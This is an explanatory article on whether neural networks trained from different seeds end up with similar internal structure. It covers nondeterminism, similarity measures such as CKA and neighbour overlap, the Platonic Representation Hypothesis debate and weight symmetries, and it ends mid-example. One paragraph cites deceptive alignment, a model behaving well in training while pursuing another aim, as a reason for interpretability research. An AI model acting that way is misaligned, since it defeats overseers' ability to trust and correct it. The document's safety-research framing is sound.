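# Reproducibility of Learned Internal Structure Across Training Runs of AI Models

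## What can differ between two training runs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that sets those numbers from data. Training starts from random values and involves more randomness along the way, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different sets of numbers. The two resulting networks usually behave much alike. Whether they also work alike internally is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs.

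### Networks, features and circuits

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights. The network is organized in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products in various combinations, and applies a simple function to each total (a common one turns negative totals into zero). The resulting list goes to the next layer. Each entry in the list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the input. A layer with 128 neurons therefore represents a photograph or a word as a point in 128-dimensional space, and one can check which other inputs lie near it.

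Training needs a score for how badly the network is doing, which researchers call the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus then supplies, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step down its slope:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

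The training program computes the slopes on a small batch of examples, changes all the weights, and repeats this with the next batch, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. A training run is one complete execution of the program, ending in one set of weights. No one ever specifies what a given neuron should stand for.

Much of the vocabulary for describing what neurons learn to do comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes. It is usually modelled as a direction in a layer's activation space, so that inputs with more of the property lie further along it. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron, and InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle. Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat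 faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so researchers also study combinations of neurons. A circuit is a set of features, with the weights that connect them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 detects cars partly by combining a window feature at the top of an image patch with a wheel feature at the bottom.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds four uses of the word "feature" in the field: a neuron, a direction, an entry in a dictionary learned by another program, and a node in a circuit. Two researchers can disagree about whether two networks "share features" simply because they are counting different objects.

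### Where the chance comes in

Most of the randomness in training is deliberate. The program sets the initial weights at random, because neurons that started out the same would all learn the same thing. It also shuffles the training examples, so their order can differ between runs. Image models often train on randomly cropped or flipped copies of the pictures (data augmentation). Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network does not depend on just a few of them. All of these random choices come from a random number generator, and a number called the seed determines its output.

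The remaining source of variation is floating-point rounding, which a seed does not control. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The essay also reports a test in which eight numbers with a true sum of zero were added in 10,000 shuffled orders, producing 102 different totals, all close to zero.

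A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, but this parallelism alone does not make runs differ. Thinking Machines show that a GPU can repeat one matrix multiplication a thousand times and return the same bits every time, because the program fixes the order of the additions. The order can vary when the units add to a shared total as each one finishes, an operation known as an atomic add. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek identifies the same cause in training, and it wrote its own low-level routines to keep the order fixed.

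Moving to another machine introduces further differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that some chips round once when computing a × b + c, while others round twice. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each generate a different random sequence from the same seed, and a standard data loader can change the order of the batches when the number of GPUs changes. Using the same seed therefore does little to make two runs match unless the hardware and software are also the same, or someone has worked to make them agree.

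Rounding differences alone can make training runs differ about as much as new initial weights do. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found this in a small image classifier that gets about 90% of its test pictures right. They varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 networks for each. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points with new initial weights, 0.25 with new data orders, and 0.22 with rounding differences in the GPU library. Whatever the source, two networks from the same group of 100 disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test pictures.

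The explanation was instability. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer can represent, in one case from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by more than ten after three. Both ended at around 90%, but as different networks, and repeated one-bit changes produced roughly as much variation as all the other sources together. Runs that stayed identical for the first 50 of 500 passes still ended up nearly as varied. Removing half of the randomness therefore doesn't remove half of the variation, because runs drift apart unless every bit matches. These were small networks of an older kind, though the same pattern appeared in a small language model.

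### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People use "reproducible" for several different things in this area, and establishing one does not settle the others. It can mean that an exact replay of a run gives identical weights, that a new seed gives a network with similar behavior, that a new seed gives a network with similar internal structure, or that an analysis tool gives the same answer when run twice on one fixed network.

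Exact replay means repeating a run with the same seed, data order and arithmetic so that the weights come out identical. This is a solvable engineering problem. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with a fixed start and fixed data still diverged on specialised hardware, but on ordinary processors their weights were still identical after 10,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues have since released a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and outsiders can recompute any of its training steps bit for bit. Exact replay is useful for showing that a developer trained a model in the declared way, but it gives no information about what a different seed would have produced.

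Models trained with different random seeds generally behave alike. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models built for research, and reports that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. But similarity in behaviour is always measured on a particular set of tests, and runs may still differ outside them.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a large gap of this sort. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and trained 278 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on statements about it, such as the distance between two cities. The networks never saw coordinates, so they had to infer the map. Only the seed differed between runs, and the final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then gave every network a short second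 training, or fine-tuning, on finding the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities came from the Americas or all four came from elsewhere. The test mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 depending on the original seed, and 216 of the 278 networks stayed within the range the researchers treated as failure. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss generalised well, so selecting runs by loss would not have helped.

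The difference between the good and bad runs was internal, and the evidence for this is causal. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to reproduce the fifth-layer representations of a good one, and the poor networks' accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained the poor networks to match the good one's outputs instead, the outputs moved closer together but accuracy stayed at about 0.07. These networks learned a toy world of cities, but a version of the experiment also worked in Pythia. In the smaller Pythia model, copying a strong seed's deep-layer representations into a weak seed raised accuracy on unfamiliar questions that chain two facts to 0.403, against 0.256 for a control. Two networks can therefore look equal on the usual measures and still differ internally in a way that affects later performance.

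Many tools for looking inside a network are themselves small networks with random starting weights, so their results can also differ between runs. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that sparse autoencoders with different random starts can learn different features. Unless researchers first run such a tool twice on one network, they can't tell whether a difference between two networks comes from the networks or from the tool.

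### Levels at which two networks can agree

"Alike inside" also needs unpacking, since two networks can match under one description and clash under another.

The strictest test is whether two networks match weight by weight. Runs from different seeds essentially never do, but the mismatch means little, because shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing what the network computes. A looser test is whether each neuron in one network has a counterpart somewhere in the other, as with the curve detectors. Networks that spread their features over many neurons may lack such counterparts and still hold the same features as directions in activation space.

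The directions that represent features can also differ, because each network has its own axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers trained from different seeds, up to the size of a small Pythia model, and concludes that their features match only after one network's space is rotated onto the other's. This matters in practice because a direction that represents some property in one network will generally represent something else if its raw numbers are copied into another.

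Two networks can also share a subspace but use different directions within it, much as two surveyors might mark out the same field with differently angled grids. Another kind of comparison ignores directions and looks only at distances between inputs, such as whether both networks place "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "lorry", and by how much. These distances can match even when one network's representation is rotated relative to the other's.

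The most abstract level is the algorithm, the sequence of steps that leads from input to answer. The standard test case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, so 8 + 7 gives 3. Small networks learn this by placing each number on a circle, and researchers found two circuits for the next step. The "clock" adds the two numbers' angles, while the "pizza" takes the midpoint between their points on the circle. Because both circuits solve the same task and can even occur in the same network, they looked like good evidence that training does not always lead to a single solution.

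McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two are versions of one method. In their account a network that adds a and b on a dial of n numbers picks a handful of frequencies f and scores each candidate answer k by roughly

score(k) = sum over f of cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, whereas the cosines partly cancel at a wrong one. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which uses a few remainders to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Many choices of frequency work, so two runs could have different features and circuits but follow the same method.

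Any two networks that do addition will agree if they are described abstractly enough, so an algorithmic claim has content only if it rules something out. McCracken and colleagues make such a claim by predicting that networks with more than one hidden layer, or with a learned encoding of the inputs, need a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of n. Their measurements fit that curve closely. The levels are also not strictly ordered. Identical weights guarantee agreement at every other level, but two networks could place their inputs at the same distances from one another and compute those positions by different steps.

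### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues speculated that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," a claim they called universality and that later work has set out to test. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that four different image classifiers contained curve detectors, as well as a less obvious feature that responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. They knew of earlier studies in which separate networks had developed highly correlated neurons, but did not think these studies decisive, because neurons that detect different things, such as fur and dogs, would also correlate.

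The word "analogous" does not specify how closely two networks must agree, and much of the later argument is about what level of agreement to require. The hypothesis also covers networks with different designs and different tasks, so two runs that differ only in their seed are the easiest case for it. Researchers often do not check even this case. Biderman and colleagues observe that when researchers identify a circuit in a language model, they typically do not know whether a run with another seed would contain it.

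Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for them in each new model. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) warns that much of the work on small networks might then be wasted.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. This is a major reason to inspect a model's internals. But developers keep retraining their models, and if the internal signs of deception move or vanish with each new seed, safety researchers and auditors have to search for them again after every run.

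## How agreement between two networks is measured

Most methods of comparing two networks start with a researcher picking a layer in each, running both on the same test inputs and recording the activations. This gives two tables, each with a row per input and a column per neuron. The methods differ in how they compare the tables, and they can give opposite answers about the same two networks.

In a toy example, a layer of two neurons in network A maps three inputs to the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Network B has the same points rotated anticlockwise by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, −1.41). Network C has A's points stretched sideways by a factor of three, to (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−3, −1).

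### Matching neurons one to one

The most literal test looks for each neuron's counterpart. The researcher correlates every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, across all the test inputs, and then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation. On the three inputs, A's neurons have the activations (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), while B's have (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). The correlations are:

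| | B's first neuron | B's second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A's first neuron | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| A's second neuron | −0.50 | 0.87 |

Both of A's neurons are most similar to B's second neuron, but only one can be paired with it. The best pairing matches A's first neuron with B's first and A's second with B's second, for an average correlation of about 0.68. Network C scores 1 because tripling a neuron's activations doesn't change its correlations.

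Neuron matching does not depend on how strongly a neuron responds, but changing only the axes lowers the score, which is a problem for networks that spread a feature over many neurons. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reports that an earlier study by Li and colleagues found counterparts across seeds for some core neurons but not for some rarer ones. Wang and colleagues then tried a looser test on image classifiers, in which a group of neurons in one network matches a group in the other if weighted sums of each group's activations can reproduce every neuron in the other group to within a set error. Even so, almost all the convolutional layers (which slide small filters across a picture) had very low similarity between seeds. Researchers also use one-to-one matching to compare the latents, or dictionary entries, of two sparse autoencoders.

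### CKA

A rotation changes what each neuron does but not how the inputs are positioned relative to one another. The Gram matrix records these relative positions, with one entry for every pair of inputs. To compute it, the researcher shifts the points so that their average is at zero, then multiplies the matching coordinates of each pair of points and adds the products. Network A's Gram matrix has rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and network B's is identical.

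Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, scores how similar two of these tables are. If K and L are the two Gram matrices,

CKA = sum of (Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. For A and B every sum is 10, so CKA is 10/√(10 × 10) = 1. For A and C it is 50/√(10 × 346), or about 0.85. By this measure B is the perfect match and C is not, the reverse of what neuron matching gave.

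*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) proposed CKA because of a flaw in some older statistics. Those statistics treat two representations as the same if any invertible linear map turns one into the other, even a map that stretches some directions more than others. When a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, an invertible linear map between the two representations nearly always exists, even if the networks are unrelated, so the score is meaningless. CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale.

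CKA also has weaknesses. The directions along which the inputs vary most dominate the score, so two networks can have a high CKA and still differ in finer detail. Adding a thousand neurons that fire at random would lower the score without changing what the network can do, because CKA also counts useless activity. Someone could also deliberately raise or lower the score with little effect on a network's behaviour, which would matter if CKA were used as a pass mark.

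### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment makes the same allowance for rotation but also finds the rotation. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the points for input i in the two networks, it looks for the rotation R that makes

sum over i of (distance from R·aᵢ to bᵢ)²

as small as possible. For A and B the answer is a turn of 45 degrees, and the remaining error is zero. No rotation can undo C's stretch, so some error is left over.

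CKA gives only a single score, while a rotation lets a researcher find where a direction in one network lies in the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* relied on a rotation to compare Pythia seeds. However, a rotation in a wide layer has many adjustable numbers and can fit a small set of inputs by luck. A sensible check is to fit it on some inputs and measure the error on others.

### Neighbour overlap

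Neighbour overlap drops the distances and keeps only who is near whom. For each input, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each network and counts how many names appear on both lists. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for input i,

neighbour overlap = average over i of (size of N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)) / k

A score of 0.3 with k = 10 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Rotating the points or scaling them all by the same factor does not change the score. Neither does any distortion that keeps the other inputs in the same order of distance from each input, even if the distances themselves change greatly.

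### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, take the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, freeze both, and train a single simple layer to join them. The score is

stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the network that supplied the upper layers

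A linear joining layer can undo both the rotation in B and the stretch in C, so stitching either network to A would not reduce performance.

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Joining a pair at any layer added at most about three percentage points of error. As a control, they stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. This added a lot of error, especially at deeper joins, so the joining layer was not solving the task by itself.

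Wang and colleagues had used similar networks, including on the same photographs, and found very little similarity. Both results can be right, because their subspace test requires a match for a neuron's whole pattern of activity, whereas stitching depends only on the part of the representation that the upper layers use. The joining layer would learn to discard the thousand random neurons described above.

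This selectivity is also the method's main limitation. If a network has an extra feature that the test task doesn't use, that feature doesn't change the stitching penalty. A low penalty on labelling photographs or predicting the next word is therefore weak evidence that two networks share rarely used structure. Researchers also need to test stitching in both directions, because a good network's lower layers may improve a weaker network even though the reverse swap fails.

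### Which tests are stricter

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines an alignment criterion as a complete pass-or-fail test. The criterion specifies which relation among the inputs the two networks must share and how much mismatch to tolerate. It also specifies the number of inputs, the layers to compare, how to normalise the activations and whether to correct for chance. A criterion P is stronger than a criterion Q if every pair of networks that passes P also passes Q.

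Shi and colleagues prove that criteria for exact agreement can be ordered by strictness. The strictest requires all the distances between inputs to be equal in the two networks. Equality up to a common scale is slightly weaker and guarantees a CKA of 1. A still weaker criterion requires only that the distances have the same order in both networks, from the closest pair of inputs in the whole set to the farthest.

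If two networks put all the distances between inputs in the same order, they must agree on the ranking of the other inputs by distance from each input, and therefore on each input's k nearest neighbours. They must also agree on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. But networks can have identical neighbour lists and different spanning trees, or the reverse.

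A distortion that changes every distance but preserves their order leaves neighbour overlap at 1 and can still lower CKA. If one study reports agreement based on neighbour overlap and another reports no agreement based on CKA, their findings may not contradict each other.

The order is strict only when agreement is exact, which it never is between real networks. In network A, the third input is equally far from the other two, so moving the first point from (0.99, 0) to (1.01, 0) switches the third input's nearest neighbour. With k = 1, the neighbour overlap between these two versions of A is two-thirds, although their CKA is above 0.999. A high CKA therefore does not guarantee a high neighbour overlap. The order leaves out neuron matching and stitching because they cannot be computed from the Gram matrices alone.

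### Chance scores and the number of test inputs

Unrelated networks do not score zero on these measures. A researcher can find the chance level by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that the first network's point for a cat goes with the second network's point for a lorry, and computing the score again. With n test inputs, neighbour overlap then averages

k / (n − 1)

For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs this is a little under 0.01. The chance level of CKA depends on the networks as well:

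√(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

Here P is a layer's participation ratio, roughly the number of directions along which its points spread out. It equals the square of the sum of the Gram matrix's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. If both layers have a ratio of 100, chance CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.1. Networks A and B each have a ratio of 4²/10 = 1.6, so chance CKA on their three inputs is 1.6/2 = 0.8. The perfect score in the toy example is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it seemed, because it rests on only three points.

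A larger set of inputs also makes neighbour overlap a stricter test. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the set, so the measure tests roughly whether both networks put cars near cars. Ten out of 15 million are less than a ten-thousandth of 1%, so the networks must agree on much finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while a language model that reads the captions picks out the same make of car in any pose. These choices count as a mismatch, although both are reasonable.

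Shi and colleagues fixed k at 10 and increased the test set from 256 to 16,384 images. For pairs of one vision model and one language model, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third with every doubling. The loss per doubling was about 14% for two vision models and under 1% for two copies of a Pythia language model trained from different seeds. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, n, the scores stayed roughly stable. A neighbour overlap is therefore hard to interpret without both k and n, and how fast it falls as n grows is also informative.

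### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

All of these choices matter in an argument that began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, for different purposes and on different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and large enough networks would recover the same world from either.

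The main evidence for agreement between vision and language models came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, then computed neighbour overlap with k = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The absolute scores were modest. Koepke and colleagues later put the overlap for one typical pair at 0.135, which is about fourteen times chance but fewer than two shared neighbours in ten on average.

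This is a harder case than two runs that differ only in their seed. But much of the dispute is about measurement, and the same measurement problems arise when comparing seeds.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that bigger models get higher scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. Wider layers raise the chance level of CKA. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to try, and researchers usually report the best pair, so luck has more opportunities. To correct for both, they shuffled the inputs repeatedly, found the best score over all layer pairs each time, and set a threshold t that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

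(score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the score is below t. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterwards 0.45. For Procrustes distance the figure fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to share local neighbourhoods but not global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

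Koepke and colleagues doubt that these neighbourhoods are very local, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. At a million images, stronger language models no longer overlapped more with the vision model than weaker ones did. Both the overlap and the advantage of stronger models held up when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. They interpret this to mean that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

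Koepke and colleagues argue that the harder test alone does not explain the drop in scores, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their overlap on the same enlarged collections than vision-language pairs did. They also ran an experiment that does not depend on k. On labelled photographs with long captions, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis, which correlates the full rankings of all pairwise distances. Longer captions increased agreement only up to a point.

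Their evidence against the upward trend is more mixed. Recent language models do not follow the trend predicted from Huh and colleagues' data when ability is measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, but they partly follow it when ability is measured by next-word prediction or commonsense completion.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the Aristotelian view. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so comparing the two scores cannot show which difference matters. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances, the share of links that two minimum spanning trees have in common. This measure rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

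They then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. With τ at 0.1, a 10% mismatch in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39. At this setting neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap 35%. With τ at 0.01 both kept less than 6%. Some fall is inevitable, since the weights can only lower the score. The more telling result is that the advantage of larger models shrank as well. You and colleagues conclude that what converges is which inputs are related, both locally and globally, rather than how far apart they are.

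Shi and colleagues applied their ordering of criteria to all four studies. The strongest form of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies that ideal learners would agree on every distance, which is the strictest criterion, but their evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom of the order. Koepke and colleagues changed the scale of the test when they enlarged the collection, which explains at least part of the collapse. The spanning trees that You and colleagues used always contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so the global measure is mostly local in practice. The remaining links agreed more often than chance, but without an established trend with size.

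Shi and colleagues disagree most sharply with Gröger and colleagues over calibration. If the reported score is the highest over all layer pairs, the pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, which may not be the pair with the most genuine agreement. In some model families the threshold grows faster with model size than the score does, so subtracting it removes a real trend along with the spurious one. In Shi and colleagues' tests, calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, but barely changed it in Pythia. When they instead compared fixed layers and normalised the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in CKA kept its sign after calibration in all four families they tested.

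This reopens the question of global convergence without settling it. Two of the four families had only three model sizes, so their trends could easily be due to chance. The results also depend heavily on the normalisation, a routine preprocessing choice. With a simpler version, the trends in BLOOMZ at middle depth reversed for CKA (from 0.70 to −1.00) and for neighbour overlap (from 0.84 to −0.92), so they are weak evidence for any hypothesis.

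The best-supported finding is that vision and language models agree on coarse neighbourhoods far more than chance would predict. Koepke and colleagues also make a good case that the models differ in fine detail, because they applied the same harder test to their same-modality controls. Claims about how global geometry changes with size are much less well supported.

### Agreement across repeated runs

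The scores above compare two finished networks. Retraining adds further chance, because the next pair of runs may fail a test that the last pair passed. Shi and colleagues deal with this by defining reliable agreement as a probability. The researcher first fixes a criterion Q, including its tolerance and procedure, for example a CKA of at least 0.99 at a given layer on a given number of inputs. The researcher also fixes how each network learns: the data distribution, the number of training examples, the type of network, the objective and the training procedure. Let p be the probability that two independent runs under these conditions pass Q. Agreement under Q is reliable at level 1 − δ if

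p ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.1, at least 90% of pairs of runs must pass. A training procedure that is reliable under a loose criterion can be unreliable under a strict one. Changes to training can also alter p, as Shi and colleagues prove for weight decay in a simple linear network.

Researchers cannot observe p directly, so they estimate it from a sample of runs. In their own training experiments, Shi and colleagues call agreement reliable only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of passing pairs is above 0.9. They call it unreliable if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 0.8, and they leave all other cases undecided. Each run belongs to only one pair, which keeps the pairs independent. Even if every pair passes, they need 29 pairs, or 58 complete training runs, to call agreement reliable.

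## Why networks computing the same function can differ inside

Two networks can score badly on most of the measures above and still give the same output for every possible input, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the function the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries of common network designs. A run's random start partly determines which of the equivalent settings it reaches, so symmetries alone could make retrained networks look different inside.

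### The symmetries, one at a time

The simplest case is a network with a single hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output. Its output is

f(x) = sum over neurons j of aⱼ × ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ stands for the input weights of neuron j, bⱼ for a constant added to its total, and aⱼ for its output weight. ReLU is the function that turns negative totals into zero. Two such neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

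|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 1 the hidden representation is (1, 0), and for x = −1 it is (0, 1).

The simplest symmetry is reordering the neurons in a layer. A layer of 128 neurons has more than 10²¹⁵ equivalent orders, and all of them give the same distances between the layer's representations of inputs.

A ReLU neuron can also be rescaled, because ReLU(3x) = 3 × ReLU(x). Tripling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weight by three doesn't change the output, and the same is true for any other positive factor. But this rescaling stretches the representation along one axis, which is how network C differed from network A in the last section.

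Duplication replaces a neuron with two copies whose output weights add up to the original one. If the original weight is 1, the copies could have weights of 0.5 each, or 5 and −4. Finally, one can add neurons that don't change the output, such as two neurons that both compute ReLU(x + 3) and have output weights of 7 and −7, or a single neuron with an output weight of zero.

All the networks in this table compute |x|:

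| Network | Representation of −1 | Representation of 1 | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 90° |
| Neurons swapped | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| First neuron rescaled by 3 | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 90° |
| First neuron duplicated | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 90° |
| Cancelling pair added | (0, 1, 2, 2) | (1, 0, 4, 4) | 22° |

The cancelling pair has the largest effect. It makes two inputs that had nothing in common look nearly alike, even though the network does not use this similarity.

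ReLU also has a less obvious symmetry. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a neuron that is active on one side of a boundary can be replaced by one that is active on the other side, if other neurons supply the linear term z.

A much larger freedom appears where no ReLU or similar function stands between two sets of weights. If a layer computes W₁x and the next step multiplies the result by W₂, then for any invertible matrix Q

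(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The matrix Q can rotate, stretch or shear the representation in any way, and the readout W₂Q⁻¹ undoes the change. ReLU rules out most of these changes because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, rotating (1, −1) anticlockwise by 90 degrees gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation then turns into (0, 1).

Transformers have this larger freedom inside their attention heads, which let a model use information from other words in the text. A head compares words by multiplying two sets of vectors, so a change of coordinates in one set can cancel a change in the other. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar freedom in how each head passes on its results, and whole heads can also swap places.

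### Linear networks allow almost any geometry

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this freedom extends in a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but it is simple enough that they could derive an exact formula for all the weight settings that reach the lowest possible training error.

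Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that learns where each of a set of items belongs in a tree of categories. They found a solution that produces correct outputs even though the items' hidden representations trace the outline of an elephant, rather than grouping items from the same branch close together as one would expect. The Gram matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the categories. Conversely, two networks with the same hidden layer can compute different functions if their readouts differ.

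They then asked whether other requirements on a network would rule out the elephant. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs did not. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights, or the smallest possible weights (discussed in the next section), restricted the geometry and forced it to reflect the task.

### Addition, duplication and scaling

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that the dissociation persists with ReLU, even though ReLU removes most of the freedom to change coordinates. They catalogued the symmetries of networks with one hidden layer, including those described above and several that depend on the activation function. They proved that, apart from reordering the neurons, every symmetry in the catalogue acts on the hidden layer only by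 adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by the inverses of these operations. A feature here is one neuron's list of activations across the test inputs.

The effect on geometry follows from how the Gram matrix is built. The matrix, which Theiss and colleagues use without the centring step, is the sum of one table per neuron. Each entry in a neuron's table is the product of that neuron's activations on a pair of inputs. Scaling a neuron's activations by 3 therefore multiplies its table by 9, duplicating a neuron adds its table a second time, and adding a feature adds a new table.

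Some of the tables have to be there and others do not. A ReLU neuron can be split into a bend and a straight line, since ReLU(z) = (|z| + z)/2. The bend lies at the neuron's boundary, where z = 0. Several neurons may share a boundary, so one adds up their bends, each weighted by the neuron's output weight times the length of its input weights. If the total is not zero, the function itself bends there, and every network that the symmetries can reach must keep at least one neuron with that boundary. Theiss and colleagues call such boundaries essential. If the total is zero, the neurons there are dispensable. In the toy example |x| bends at 0, so the boundary at 0 is essential, while the two neurons with a boundary at −3 cancel. The geometry therefore splits into two parts:

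Gram matrix = sum of γᵢ × (table of essential feature i) + sum of γₖ × (table of auxiliary feature k)

Rescaling can give each γ any positive value without changing the function, so a feature's weight in the Gram matrix need not be related to how much the feature contributes to the output.

Theiss and colleagues illustrate the problem with XOR, a standard small task. The inputs are the four points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the network must tell whether the two signs differ. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons from different random starts. Of these, 296 reached a loss of almost zero, and they fell into six types. Three of the types depend only on x₂ − x₁ and the other three only on x₁ + x₂. Leaving out an overall scale, the most common type in each family computes

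|x₂ − x₁| − 1 (83 runs)

1 − |x₁ + x₂| (88 runs)

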